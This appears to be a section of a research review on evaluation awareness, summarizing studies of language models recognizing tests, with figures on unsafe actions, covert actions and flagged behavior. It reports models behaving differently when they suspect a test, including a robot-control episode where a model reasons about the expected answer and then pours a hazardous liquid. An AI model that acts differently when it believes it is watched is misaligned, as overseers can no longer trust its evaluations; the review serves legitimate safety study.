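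Counting how often a model says it is being tested underestimates how often it recognizes a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is often aware of being tested and doesn't always say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that in all six models studied, a simple classifier could use internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the caution, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, then decided that it was probably supposed to pour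 the liquid, and poured it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that directly manipulate models' recognition of being tested, with mixed results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, the same manipulation had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A third changed the models' internal sense of being tested, which shifted their behavior in different directions depending on the model.

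Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, if it behaves carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered that AISI's cybersecurity challenges might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know whether this influenced Astra's attacks. If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw in training.

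An overseer can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real work. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. That is far below Apollo's figures but above the 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real continuation of a task, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so the improvement isn't explained by test recognition that appears in the reasoning, though it could still come from recognition that Astra didn't mention.
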